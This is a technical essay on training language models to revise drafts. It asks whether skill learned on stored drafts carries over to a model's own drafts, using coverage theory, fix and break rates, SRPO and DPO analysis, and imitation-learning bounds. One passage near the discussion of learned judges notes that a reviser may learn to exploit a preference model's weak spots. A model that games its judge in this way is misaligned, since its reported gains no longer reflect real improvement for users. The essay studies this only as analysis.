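# Do models trained to revise fixed drafts fail when they revise their own?

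## Revising a given draft and revising one's own

To revise, a language model takes a question and a draft answer and writes a new answer that is supposed to be better. In practice, the draft is often the model's own, and the model sometimes revises it more than once. However, some methods for teaching revision train the model only on a stored dataset of answers written by people or other systems, usually before training began. Whether the skill carries over to the model's own drafts is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a failure.

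A model trained to revise fixed drafts could have trouble with its own drafts if they contain different kinds of errors. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) includes a maths question that can illustrate this: if a number n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, what remainder does (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) leave? The three factors can be replaced by 4, 6 and 8, whose product is 192, so the remainder is 3. Suppose a stored dataset contains a wrong draft that adds the factors instead of multiplying them, gets 18, and answers 4. A model trained on many drafts like this may learn to check whether the operation fits the question. But its own draft could contain a different error. In the draft printed in the paper, Kumar and colleagues' model correctly multiplies to get 192, then makes a mistake in the last division and gives the remainder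 as 1. A model that has learned to recompute every step will probably find this mistake, but one that has learned to look for the wrong operation may well approve the draft.

### Notation

The notation follows *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024). A question is x, a draft is y and a revision is y′. A policy is anything that assigns probabilities to possible answers. The behaviour policy μ is whatever produced the answers in the training dataset, whether people, an older model or a mixture. The generator π writes a first answer to x. The reviser π† takes x and y and writes y′. One network can do both jobs, as in that paper, where it acts as the reviser whenever the prompt contains a draft.

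With these symbols the mismatch fits on two lines:

- In training, y and y′ both come from μ(·|x), independently of each other.
- In use, y comes from π(·|x), y′ comes from π†(·|y, x), and a second round draws its answer from π†(·|y′, x).

A *fixed draft* stays the same however the model changes. An *own draft* comes from the current version of the model that will revise it. When the same network generates and revises drafts, its own drafts change during training, because every training step that alters the reviser also alters the generator.

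### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model an input and a target text and raises the probability of that text token by token. To teach revision, the input is a question with a flawed draft and the target is a good answer. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, with a record of which one a judge preferred. This simple format may hide how strong the preference was, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Preference training works on whole answers and also shows the model what to avoid, which Lambert (2025) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward may come from an answer checker or from a second model trained on stored pairs to predict preferences. Offline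 preference methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) train the model directly on the stored pairs, without new answers or a reward model.

The relevant difference between these methods is where the training text comes from. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call learning on-policy when the model trains on its own current output and off-policy when the text comes from elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and offline preference training are off-policy, while reinforcement learning on fresh answers is on-policy. Lambert notes that people who work on preference training also use the term more loosely, calling data on-policy if an earlier checkpoint of the same model wrote it, such as the one from just before preference training. This section uses the strict sense, because a draft from an earlier checkpoint is still a fixed draft.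 Concern about training on one set of situations and acting in another predates language models and led to methods such as DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which runs the learner, has an expert label the situations it reaches, and retrains on everything collected so far.

Statisticians call this mismatch *covariate shift*, meaning that the inputs change between training and use while the right response to each input stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. A reviser's input is the question together with the draft. Whether people would prefer y′ to y depends on the question and the two texts, not on who wrote the draft, so the move from stored drafts to the model's own is a fairly pure case of covariate shift. A reviser that had learned the best response to every possible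 draft would lose nothing in the move, but a real one has seen a limited sample of drafts and must generalise from them.

How far it must generalise is a matter of *coverage*, the extent to which the training data include the inputs met in use. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, make this exact. The behaviour policy μ covers a policy π if there is a constant C such that, for every question and every answer,

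π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ≤ C.

If the division slip above counts as a single draft, and the model writes it 20 times in 100 while μ writes it once in 1,000, the ratio for that draft is 200. If μ never writes it, no finite C is large enough. A reviser's average error on its own first drafts can be at most C times its average error on drafts from μ. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so a finite C may exist but be too large for this bound to be useful. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues count a behaviour as available to a model only if it occurs with at least some threshold frequency.

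### How the drafts can differ

Fixed drafts can differ from a model's own drafts in several ways, and an experiment that swaps one for the other may change all of them at once.

The most obvious difference is that people, older models and the model in training make different mistakes, as in the two drafts of the remainder question. The size of this gap depends on the dataset. Kumar and colleagues use "fixed" for first attempts by their model before training, and "self-generated" for attempts by the model as training changes it. Both come from versions of the same model, so the gap is presumably smaller than it would be with human-written drafts.

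The share of correct drafts can also change between training and use, even if the mistakes are of the same kind. Kumar and colleagues build one training set only from cases in which a wrong first attempt becomes a right second one, so a model trained on it never sees a draft it should leave alone. They also build an extended version that includes cases in which both attempts are right. Choi and colleagues use each preference pair in both directions, so the better answer serves as the draft half the time, and the loss then favours repeating it. In use, nothing fixes the share of good drafts at half, and a strong model answering easy questions may produce nine correct drafts in ten.

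From the second round on, the drafts are themselves revisions. Choi and colleagues run their reviser for up to five rounds, but no draft in their dataset is a revision of another answer, because both answers in a pair come independently from μ. Kumar and colleagues train for a single round and warn that later rounds may be less effective. Revisions are likely to be unusual drafts, because the mistakes still in them are ones the reviser has either already failed to fix or just introduced.

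Because these differences occur together, a drop in performance on a model's own drafts does not by itself show which of them caused it. The change of drafts may not be the cause at all. The same weights that produced a model's mistakes must also detect them, so those mistakes could be hard to correct however much the model had practised on them. Exposure bias is a separate problem that arises within a single answer, when a generator trained on reference text has to continue from its own text.

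### What counts as failure

Suppose a reviser raises accuracy by ten percentage points on stored drafts that it did not see in training. On its own drafts, it might raise accuracy by only four. That is a failure of transfer, and a developer who tested only on stored drafts would have overstated the gain, but the revision is still worthwhile if it takes little extra computation. The reviser might also leave accuracy unchanged, which wastes the extra computation, or lower it, in which case the user would have done better to keep the draft.

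People mean different things when they argue about whether self-revision "works". A smaller gain on a model's own drafts than on given drafts does not establish harm, and a positive gain on its own drafts does not show that the skill transferred in full. A gain of zero can come from two kinds of reviser that would be very different for users. Training may end in behaviour collapse, where the model hardly changes any draft, or the model may make many changes whose repairs and damage cancel out.

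### Fix rate, break rate and revision gain

Telling such cases apart requires comparing each answer before and after revision. The *fix rate* is the share of wrong drafts that revision makes right, and the *break rate* is the share of right drafts that it makes wrong. The *revision gain* is accuracy after one revision minus accuracy before it. In a made-up example, three revisers each receive the same 100 drafts, 60 right and 40 wrong.

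| Reviser | Wrong drafts fixed (of 40) | Right drafts broken (of 60) | Fix rate | Break rate | Accuracy after | Revision gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 30% | 10% | 66% | +6 points |
| B | 6 | 0 | 15% | 0% | 66% | +6 points |
| C | 30 | 24 | 75% | 40% | 66% | +6 points |

All three raise accuracy from 60% to 66%. B changes few answers and does little harm, while C fixes most of the wrong answers but breaks two in five of the right ones. The accuracy figures alone can't distinguish them, because they fit any number of breaks from 0 to 34, as long as there are six more fixes than breaks.

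The three measures obey an identity that Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, sets out. If a is the share of drafts that are right before revision, then

revision gain = (1 − a) × fix rate − a × break rate.

This formula is arithmetic and assumes nothing about how models behave. For reviser A it gives 0.4 × 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06. If A's two rates stay the same but 90 of 100 drafts are right, A fixes 3 drafts and breaks 9, so accuracy falls by 6 points. At these rates, revision helps when fewer than 75% of the drafts are right and hurts when more are. In general, for revision to help, the fix rate must exceed the break rate multiplied by a/(1 − a), which is 1.5 when 60% of drafts are right and 9 when 90% are.

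A change in the share of correct drafts can turn a gain into an equally large loss even if the reviser's skill at each kind of draft stays the same. A comparison of fixed and own drafts that reports only gains cannot rule this out. Reporting separate rates for correct and wrong drafts helps but does not fully solve the problem, because a strong model's wrong drafts tend to be on hard questions, which may lower the fix rate regardless of who wrote the draft. Reitich treats the rates as properties of the whole set-up (the model, the instruction, the tasks, the source of the draft, and the rule for success), not of the model alone. The cleanest comparison therefore keeps the questions and the instruction constant and changes only the drafts.

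The rates also need a yes-or-no standard that applies equally before and after revision. For maths, the standard can be whether the answer matches the known one, and for code, whether it passes a set of tests. A summary has no single correct version, but a judge can compare it with a reference summary, and a revision counts as a break if it loses that comparison when the draft would have won. A fix rate needs a baseline as well. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) gives one for questions with four options: a model that learns its answer was wrong and guesses among the other three will fix a third of its errors without any insight into them.

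Papers use different names for the fix rate and the break rate. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "critique score" for the fix rate and "confidence level" for the share of right drafts that stay right, which is one minus the break rate. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) calls the two rates the recovery rate and the harm rate, and Reitich calls them correction and corruption.

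Differences in denominator are more likely to mislead readers than differences in name. Many papers, including Kumar and colleagues' and *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), report fixes and breaks as shares of *all* problems. Reviser A would then show 12% fixes and 6% breaks, where the rates defined above are 30% and 10%. Papers that use the terms "fix rate" and "break rate" also differ in their denominators. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which applies the terms to predictions at successive layers inside a network, divides by all items, whereas the "break-rate" of *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) is a share of the error-free drafts only. Kumar and colleagues even combine a fix figure taken over wrong drafts and a break figure taken over all problems in one sentence of their results. If a paper gives the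 accuracy before revision, a, shares of all problems can be converted to the rates defined above by dividing the share of fixes by 1 − a and the share of breaks by a.

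## What the preference objective proves about new drafts

Choi and colleagues give the best theoretical reason to expect a reviser to cope with unfamiliar drafts. Their method, Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization (SRPO), trains a generator and a reviser only on stored preference pairs, but they prove that its optimal solution does not depend on μ, the behaviour policy that produced the pairs. If trained models also had this property, the mismatch between fixed drafts and their own drafts would hardly matter, but they have it only under conditions that real preference data are unlikely to meet.

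### The game and its ideal reviser

Let p(y′ ≻ y | x) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y′ to y as an answer to x. SRPO starts from a game between the generator π and the reviser π†:

min over π, max over π† of E[ p(y′ ≻ y | x) − β KL(π† ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ],

where y comes from π(·|x) and y′ from π†(·|y, x). The reviser does well when people prefer its answer to the draft, and the generator does well when its draft leaves little to improve. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The two KL terms charge each player for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood before preference training, and β sets the price.

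The reviser's half of the problem splits into a separate problem for each draft. Given y, it has to spread probability over possible revisions so that the average preference, minus the KL charge, is as high as possible. The solution has a well-known form:

π†*(y′|y, x) = π_ref(y′|y, x) · exp(p(y′ ≻ y | x)/β) / Z(y, x),

where Z(y, x) makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the ideal reviser starts from what the reference model would write with this draft in its prompt, then raises each candidate according to how often people prefer it to the draft. Suppose people prefer a candidate to the draft 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, its odds against a plain copy of the draft rise by a factor of e², about 7. With β = 0.01, the value in Choi and colleagues' language experiments, the factor is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

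If the reviser is ideal, the generator's penalty for a draft y is β log Z(y, x), so the ideal generator writes y with probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)/Z(y, x). Z is large when the reference model often writes something people prefer to y. The ideal generator therefore favours drafts that are hard to improve on more than the reference model does.

Neither formula contains μ, because the game is defined without a dataset. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, study the same game and prove that it has exactly one solution for any preference function if both KL penalty weights are positive and the reference model gives every answer some probability. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, derive the same kind of formula with any function that scores a draft and response in place of p.

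### Fitting it to stored pairs

To train on a dataset, Choi and colleagues need an equation that the ideal reviser satisfies and that involves only a stored pair. Taking logarithms of the formula above gives

p(y′ ≻ y | x) = β log[π†*(y′|y, x)/π_ref(y′|y, x)] + β log Z(y, x).

The trouble is Z, which sums over every possible answer. But the equation also holds when the revision is an exact copy of the draft, in which case p is ½ by convention. Subtracting that version from the general one removes Z:

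p(y′ ≻ y | x) − ½ = β { log[π†*(y′|y, x)/π_ref(y′|y, x)] − log[π†*(y|y, x)/π_ref(y|y, x)] }.

The right-hand side compares how much training has raised the probability of the revision with how much it has raised the probability of copying the draft. SRPO's reviser loss is the squared difference between the two sides, averaged over pairs where both y and y′ came from μ. The dataset records only the winner of each pair, so the loss uses 1 or 0 in place of the probability p. This works because least squares fits the average of repeated labels, and that average is p. A second, joint loss links the reviser to the generator in a similar way. A weight α mixes the two losses, with α = 1 giving the reviser loss alone and α = 0 the joint loss alone.

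The reviser loss is a weighted sum of squares, one for each pair of answers, and μ only sets the weights. The ideal reviser makes every square zero, so changing the weights does not change the solution, provided no weight is zero.

Such a perfect fit exists because the reviser has a separate distribution for every draft. With three possible answers, it has six free numbers, two for each draft, to satisfy six equations. DPO in effect gives each answer one score, so with three answers it has only two free differences between scores to fit three pairwise preferences. Usually no setting fits all three, and the best compromise depends on which pairs appear most often. Pásztor and colleagues give the example of a population that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model trained without the A–C comparison ranks A first, and one trained without A–B ranks B first.

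Under the Bradley–Terry model, each answer has a hidden score, and p depends only on the difference between two scores. If human preferences had this form, one score per answer would fit every pair, and with unlimited data on all pairs DPO's solution would not depend on μ either. SRPO's independence from μ is therefore an advantage over DPO only when one score per answer cannot describe what people prefer.

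### The three-answer example

Choi and colleagues illustrate the claim with one question and three possible answers. The first three columns below give the share of people who prefer the answer in the row to the one in the column. The last two columns average these shares over opposing answers drawn from a uniform μ and from a skewed μ that produces answer 1 with probability 70% and each of the other two with probability 15%.

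| Answer | Over 0 | Over 1 | Over 2 | Average, uniform μ | Average, skewed μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Answer 2 beats both other answers head to head and also has the best average under uniform sampling. Under the skewed μ, most comparisons are against answer 1, which answer 0 beats almost every time, so answer 0 has the best average even though seven in ten people prefer answer 2 to it.

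When the reference model is uniform, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a close relative of DPO, ranks answers by these averages. DPO does too in this example, because the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each answer's average win rate. In Choi and colleagues' run, with 10,000 training pairs from each μ, DPO and IPO choose answer 2 in the uniform case and answer 0 in the skewed one, while SRPO chooses answer 2 both times. The formula they print for DPO doesn't match this result, because it averages log-odds and would pick answer 0 even under uniform sampling. SRPO's result does match its formula. With the run's settings of β = 1 and a uniform reference, the ideal generator favors answer 2, with a probability of 39% against 36% for answer 0, whatever μ is.

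However, the run supports the theorem less than it appears to. Choi and colleagues set α to 0 "for simplicity", which leaves only the joint loss. That loss imposes three equations, one for each pair of different answers, on eight free numbers, two in the generator and six in the reviser. Even a generator that picks all three answers equally often can reach zero loss if the reviser compensates. The loss alone therefore did not force the choice of answer 2, so the starting point and the optimiser must have contributed. Any α strictly between 0 and 1 removes this problem, because the reviser loss then determines the reviser and the joint loss determines the generator. The joint loss alone also fell short of the best results in their language experiments.

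The skewed dataset also includes every comparison. The rarest, between answers 0 and 2, makes up about 4.5% of the dataset, or roughly 450 pairs, which is plenty to estimate a 70% preference. The example therefore tests whether SRPO tolerates unequal weights, but not what happens when some drafts are missing.

The same three answers also show that independence from μ does not guarantee the same win rate on every distribution of drafts. With β = 0.1, which gives the reviser clear preferences, and an unchanged draft counted as half a win, the ideal reviser's win rate is 85% against drafts from the skewed μ, 70% against drafts from the uniform μ, and only 49% against the ideal generator's drafts. The reviser responds to any given draft the same way in all three cases. Its win rate is lower on the generator's drafts because 87% of them are answer 2, and nothing beats answer 2. The theory therefore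 predicts a drop in the win rate on a model's own drafts even when the skill transfers perfectly.

The ideal reviser is also optimized only to beat the draft it receives. Given answer 1, it writes answer 0 in 91% of cases, because answer 0 beats answer 1 more reliably than answer 2 does. Given answer 0, it writes answer 2 in 88% of cases. A second round is therefore useful here, and it starts from a draft the reviser wrote.

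### Drafts the data leave out

The game averages over drafts from π, while the loss averages over drafts from μ. This difference matters a great deal for any reviser that doesn't satisfy the equation at every pair, and is irrelevant for one that does. The perfect fit was possible because the reviser has a separate distribution for each draft, but this also means that no term of the loss constrains what the reviser does with a draft that μ never produces.

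Suppose, for example, that the only possible answers to the remainder question from Kumar and colleagues are the right one (3), the adding slip (4) and the division slip (1). People prefer the right answer to either wrong one 90% of the time and are indifferent between the wrong ones. The reference model is uniform and β = 0.1. The stored answers include 3 and 4 but never 1. Both revisers in the table have a training loss of zero.

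| Draft | In the stored data? | Reviser P ends up right | Reviser Q ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (right) | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| 4 (adding slip) | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| 1 (division slip) | No | 96% | 0% |

P is the ideal reviser. Q always copies the division slip, and a third reviser that always changed it to the adding slip would fit the data equally well. A test on stored drafts could not distinguish P from Q. But if 80 out of 100 of the model's own drafts are right and the other 20 contain the division slip, P raises accuracy from 80% to 96%, while Q lowers it to 77%.

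Real revisers are neural networks, which use the same weights for every draft, so practice on one kind of mistake also changes the response to others. Whether this helps depends on what the drafts have in common in the network's internal representations. Song and colleagues tested the corresponding question for answers in a simulation with 100 possible answers, each described by 16 shared features. They trained only on comparisons among the first 50. The best answer was not among those, yet both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised its probability. They then removed the shared features and trained with DPO on half of 500 unrelated answers. The average probability of the other half rose, although the data contained no information about their quality. A reviser resembles the first simulation if it has learned to recompute every step, and the second if it has memorised a response to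 each type of mistake. The theorem does not determine which kind of reviser training will produce.

### Rewrites in place of edits

Both the draft and the revision need coverage. The reviser's error on a pair is the gap between the two sides of SRPO's equation. In use, its average squared error is at most its average squared error on stored pairs multiplied by the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) for drafts and the largest value of π†(y′|y, x)/μ(y′|x) for revisions. If the first ratio is 200, as for the division slip in the earlier coverage example, and the reviser writes some revision half the time where μ writes it once in 20, the bound allows the average squared error to grow 2,000-fold. Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO also has two coverage factors, one for each answer in a pair.

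The second ratio can be enormous because the two answers in a stored pair are independent samples from μ, so the "revision" was sampled without the draft as input. When people revise a long proof or program, they often change one line and keep the rest. Two independent attempts will almost never differ in just one line, so the data contain almost no comparisons between a draft and a light edit of it. The reviser's tendency to edit has to come from the reference model, or from generalising across pairs of very different texts.

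Choi and colleagues' prompt for summaries is consistent with this. They show the model the previous version as an "example summary" and ask for a precise and concise summary of the post, but don't ask it to correct anything. Writing a new version is a good way to revise a summary of a few dozen words, but doing the same with a long chain of reasoning discards most of what the draft had right.

Choi and colleagues object to supervised fine-tuning for revision because the model can learn to predict the good answer from the question and ignore the draft. SRPO reduces this risk but does not remove it. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reference model treats all candidates alike, the ideal reviser ranks possible revisions in the same order for every draft. The draft affects only how strongly the reviser favours the better ones.

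### When the network or the data fall short

The proof also assumes that the reviser can represent the ideal solution. Suppose that on some type of question a network cannot distinguish flawed drafts from sound ones, and that people prefer an alternative answer to the flawed drafts 90% of the time and to the sound drafts 30% of the time. The loss then has a target of +0.4 for flawed drafts and −0.2 for sound ones, and a network that has to give the same response to both is trained towards the weighted average. If 80% of stored drafts are flawed, that average is +0.28, which favours replacing the draft. If only 20% of the model's own drafts are flawed, the best compromise for them would be −0.08, which favours keeping it. The solution therefore depends on μ again, and the reviser is fitted to the stored drafts at the expense of the model's own.

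This probably happens often, since spotting a flaw is the hard part of revision. Using one network as both generator and reviser also limits what that network can represent, whereas the theorem assumes the two can take any form.

Finally, the theorem concerns the average over unlimited data. In the three-answer example, each comparison recurs hundreds of times, so the average label comes close to p. The summarisation dataset that Choi and colleagues use has 93,000 preference pairs, and the same two long texts will rarely appear together more than once. With a single label per pair and β = 0.01, the loss is lowest when the log-ratio gap is 50 in favour of whichever answer won, even if the next judge would have chosen the other. The network can learn something like a probability from such labels only because it tends to treat similar pairs alike.

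### What coverage theory adds

General research on preference learning gives a better idea of how much missing coverage hurts performance. Most of it is about models that write answers from scratch, so it applies to revisers by analogy, with the question and draft together treated as the question.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need *global* coverage, meaning that μ must cover every policy, not just the one that training is supposed to find. Their argument for DPO uses three answers. The reference model, which also supplies the data, covers only two of them. A trained policy can match human scores on those two almost exactly and still give each slightly too little probability. The remainder goes to the third answer, which is absent from the data. The KL penalty for this should be infinite, but DPO doesn't apply it because it computes the penalty only on stored answers. SRPO likewise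 computes its KL terms only on stored pairs. Song and colleagues conjecture that other offline methods of this type fail in the same way, though they do not analyse SRPO.

Reinforcement learning with a learned reward needs less coverage. It samples from the current model and applies the KL penalty to those samples, which keeps the final policy within a known distance of the reference model. Only policies within that distance need coverage. Song and colleagues add that the ratio can still be very large for those policies, so even this weaker condition can be demanding.

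They also tried a low-compute hybrid that keeps DPO's loss on stored pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples. For a summarisation model with 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 44% to 50%, and the distance from the reference model fell by nearly a third. A developer could similarly penalise a reviser for diverging from the reference model when it revises its own drafts. That might prevent erratic behaviour on unfamiliar drafts, but it would not teach the reviser to repair them.

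*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes how theorists have relaxed the requirement that stored data cover every policy, so that it need only cover a single good one. Even the relaxed requirements are still demanding. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) allows μ to differ from the reference model, but requires μ to cover every action available to the reference model in the situations that the optimal policy visits. For a reviser, those situations are drafts, but the drafts it revises in use come from its actual generator, which may be far from optimal.

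*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO on a fixed dataset with a version that, in each round, samples new pairs from the current model, has them labeled with preferences and retrains. Each round moves the model closer to the target, which improves coverage and makes the next batch more informative. Let C measure how poorly the starting model covers the target, R how far away the target may be, and ε the error that remains. Up to constants and minor factors, any method limited to pairs from the starting model needs about C/ε² of them in the worst case, while the on-policy version needs about R²/ε² or C·ln(R/ε), whichever is larger. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 100,000 pairs for the first and about 4,000 for the second.

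Both methods need on the order of C pairs before they learn much, so on-policy sampling does not make up for very poor initial coverage. The result also assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a simple class of models and a judge whose labels follow the true preferences. Stored data can also help in this theory. Kim and colleagues show that two rounds are enough, with no dependence on C, if half of each batch comes from a fixed set designed in advance to spread comparisons evenly over the model's features. Ordinary preference datasets are not designed this way, but a developer who knew which mistakes a model tends to make could collect stored drafts that cover them.

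Fresh drafts need new labels, and collecting them from people during training is slow and expensive. Pásztor and colleagues instead train their reviser on the current model's drafts and use a learned preference model to judge them. This solves the coverage problem for the reviser but moves it to the preference model, which was trained on a limited set of comparisons. They list the need for a representative preference function as a key limitation.

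A learned judge can be much more reliable on some comparisons than on others. Formenti and colleagues trained five preference models on separate parts of one dataset and compared their average verdict with that of a language model standing in for human judges. The two verdicts matched 92% of the time on the tenth of held-out comparisons where the five models agreed most, and 59% of the time on the tenth where they agreed least. They also trained a pair of models to produce comparisons that the preference models would disagree on. Of the trained pair's comparisons, 34% reached the level of disagreement found in the top 10% of the untrained pair's. A reviser trained against a learned judge isn't told to look for the judge's weak spots, but it gains whenever the judge overrates a revision, so it may find them anyway.

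## Error bounds for a model that acts on its own mistakes

When a model revises over several rounds, each answer it writes becomes its next draft. A bad revision can therefore produce an unfamiliar draft, which makes another bad revision more likely. The same feedback occurs in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert, and theorists have derived bounds on how fast the errors can grow. These bounds apply only partly to revision, because a reviser can encounter unfamiliar drafts before it has made any mistake.

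### Copying an expert from recordings

In *behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, a developer records an expert at work, then trains a model by supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation, or *state*. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that learns to stop at a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always braking at the next, so the model can predict each action well from the previous one. On the road, the previous action is the car's own, so one mistaken touch of the brake leads it to keep braking.

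Suppose a task takes T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of a run. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states in the *expert's* runs. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of the number of steps:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

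The bound follows from comparing a learner and an expert that start the same run. Until they first disagree, they are in the same states and incur the same costs. Their first disagreement happens in a state that the expert reached, so ε includes it. The chance that they have disagreed by any given step is at most the sum of the error rates at the individual steps, which is Tε. After disagreeing, the learner might incur the full cost of 1 at every step, so the expected extra cost is at most Tε per step, or T²ε over the whole run.

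With ε = 0.02 and T = 5, the bound is 0.5, out of a possible total of 5. A learner can reach it if it is wrong 10% of the time at the first step and never wrong in the expert's later states. Its average error is 2%, but if a first mistake ruins all five steps, the expected total is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps, the same argument gives εT(T+1)/2, or 0.3.

Quadratic growth can occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a case in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. The learner errs with probability ε when the previous item is correct, but in use it must rely on its own previous prediction. For ε = 0.02, the paper's formula gives 0.28 expected mistakes over 5 items and about 38 over 100. If mistakes didn't carry over, the figures would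 be 0.1 and 2.

Even so, these bounds are upper limits, not predictions. For the 100-item sequence, T²ε is 200, twice the number of possible mistakes. Spencer and colleagues tested behaviour cloning on seven common control tasks, with 25 expert runs each, and it scored within the expert's margin of error on nearly all of them. On a simulated one-legged hopper, for instance, it scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554. They conclude that these tasks are too easy to show compounding, because the learner can represent the expert's behaviour almost perfectly.

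### DAgger

When errors compound, more recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer a kart around a floating track in a video game. Training on more laps by a human driver did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a controller they trained to copy an expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further back and the recordings never showed how to get free.

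DAgger collects the missing examples by letting the learner get into trouble and asking the expert what to do there:

1. Record the expert and train a first learner on the recorded states and actions.
2. Run the current learner and save the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action to take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, keeping everything collected earlier.
5. Train the next learner on the whole dataset.
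6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, then keep the learner that does best in validation.

In the general version, the expert also takes some of the actions in step 2, but less often as training proceeds. This stops the poor early learners from filling the dataset with states that a better learner would never reach. On the kart track, the learner stopped falling off altogether after 15 iterations.

The bound for a learner of this kind uses a different error rate. Now ε is the learner's disagreement with the expert on the states that the *learner* reaches. A further symbol, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that

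J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

The proof starts with a run in which the expert takes every step. The learner then takes the first step, then the first two, and so on until it takes all T. Each change replaces one expert action with the learner's, in a state the learner has reached by itself, and the expert finishes the run. The change has an effect only if the two actions differ, and then it adds at most u to the total loss. Summing over the T changes bounds the added loss by uTε.

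With ε = 0.02, T = 5 and u = 1, this bound is 0.1, a fifth of the cloning bound. The value u = 1 applies when the loss at each step measures only whether the learner disagrees with the expert. If one mistake causes errors at every later step, u can be as large as T, and with u = 5 both bounds are 0.5.

The comparison also assumes a 2% error rate in both cases, but one rate is measured on the expert's states and the other on the learner's own, which may well be harder. If the learner's error on its own states is 10%, DAgger's bound also rises to 0.5. DAgger's guarantee has an additional term that shrinks with more iterations. After roughly uT iterations, the proof shows only that this term is below some constant, which could be much larger than 0.1. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not generally have.

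How much DAgger helps depends partly on how much of the input comes from the learner. Ross and colleagues also trained a program to read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess at the previous letter as part of the input. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. They note that the learner's output affected only a small part of the input here. In repeated revision, the whole draft comes from the learner.

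### The first round of revision

To apply these results to revision, let the state be the question plus the current draft, the action be the new answer, the expert be an ideal reviser, and T be the number of rounds. Two good revisions rarely match word for word, so an action has to mean a kind of answer, such as a correct one or one with a division error.

In a recording of such an expert, each state results from the expert's previous action, and the data include the expert's next action. Stored preference pairs differ because the two answers in a pair are independent samples, and even the preferred one may be wrong.

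The cloning proof therefore fails at the outset, because it assumes that the learner and the expert start from the same states. With T = 1, the classical bound is ε, because the first step involves no covariate shift. A reviser trained on stored drafts faces covariate shift at the first step, because the draft it revises comes from the generator π, not from μ.

Bounds for this round are easy to derive. Let ℓ(y) be the probability that the reviser gives a bad answer to draft y, and let ε be the average of ℓ over stored drafts. For a given question x, its average loss on the model's own drafts is

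Σ π(y|x) ℓ(y) = ε + Σ [π(y|x) − μ(y|x)] ℓ(y).

The last sum is largest if the reviser always fails on drafts that are more likely under π than under μ, and never fails on the others. It then equals the *total variation distance* (TV) between π and μ, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. So the loss is at most ε + TV.

Another bound comes from writing each term π(y|x)ℓ(y) as μ(y|x)ℓ(y) times the ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x). If no ratio exceeds C, the loss is at most Cε, which is the coverage bound for first drafts. Both bounds require ε to be measured on the reviser's actual answers to stored drafts, not taken from SRPO's training loss.

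The remainder question shows how the two bounds differ. Suppose 60% of the model's own drafts are right, 20% contain the adding slip and 20% contain the division slip. Half of the stored drafts are right, and most of the wrong ones contain the adding slip. The reviser's loss on stored drafts is 0.02.

| Division slips among stored drafts | C | Cε | ε + TV | Worst possible loss on own drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
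| 5% | 4 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| None | Infinite | No bound | 0.32 | 0.22 |

When division slips make up 5% of the stored drafts, Cε is exact. A reviser that failed on all of them would have a stored loss of at least 0.05, so one with a stored loss of 0.02 must handle most of them. When division slips are rare or absent, Cε is too large to be useful, since no loss can exceed 1. The other bound is still useful because the worst reviser in the last two rows fails on every division slip, but these make up only a fifth of the model's drafts.

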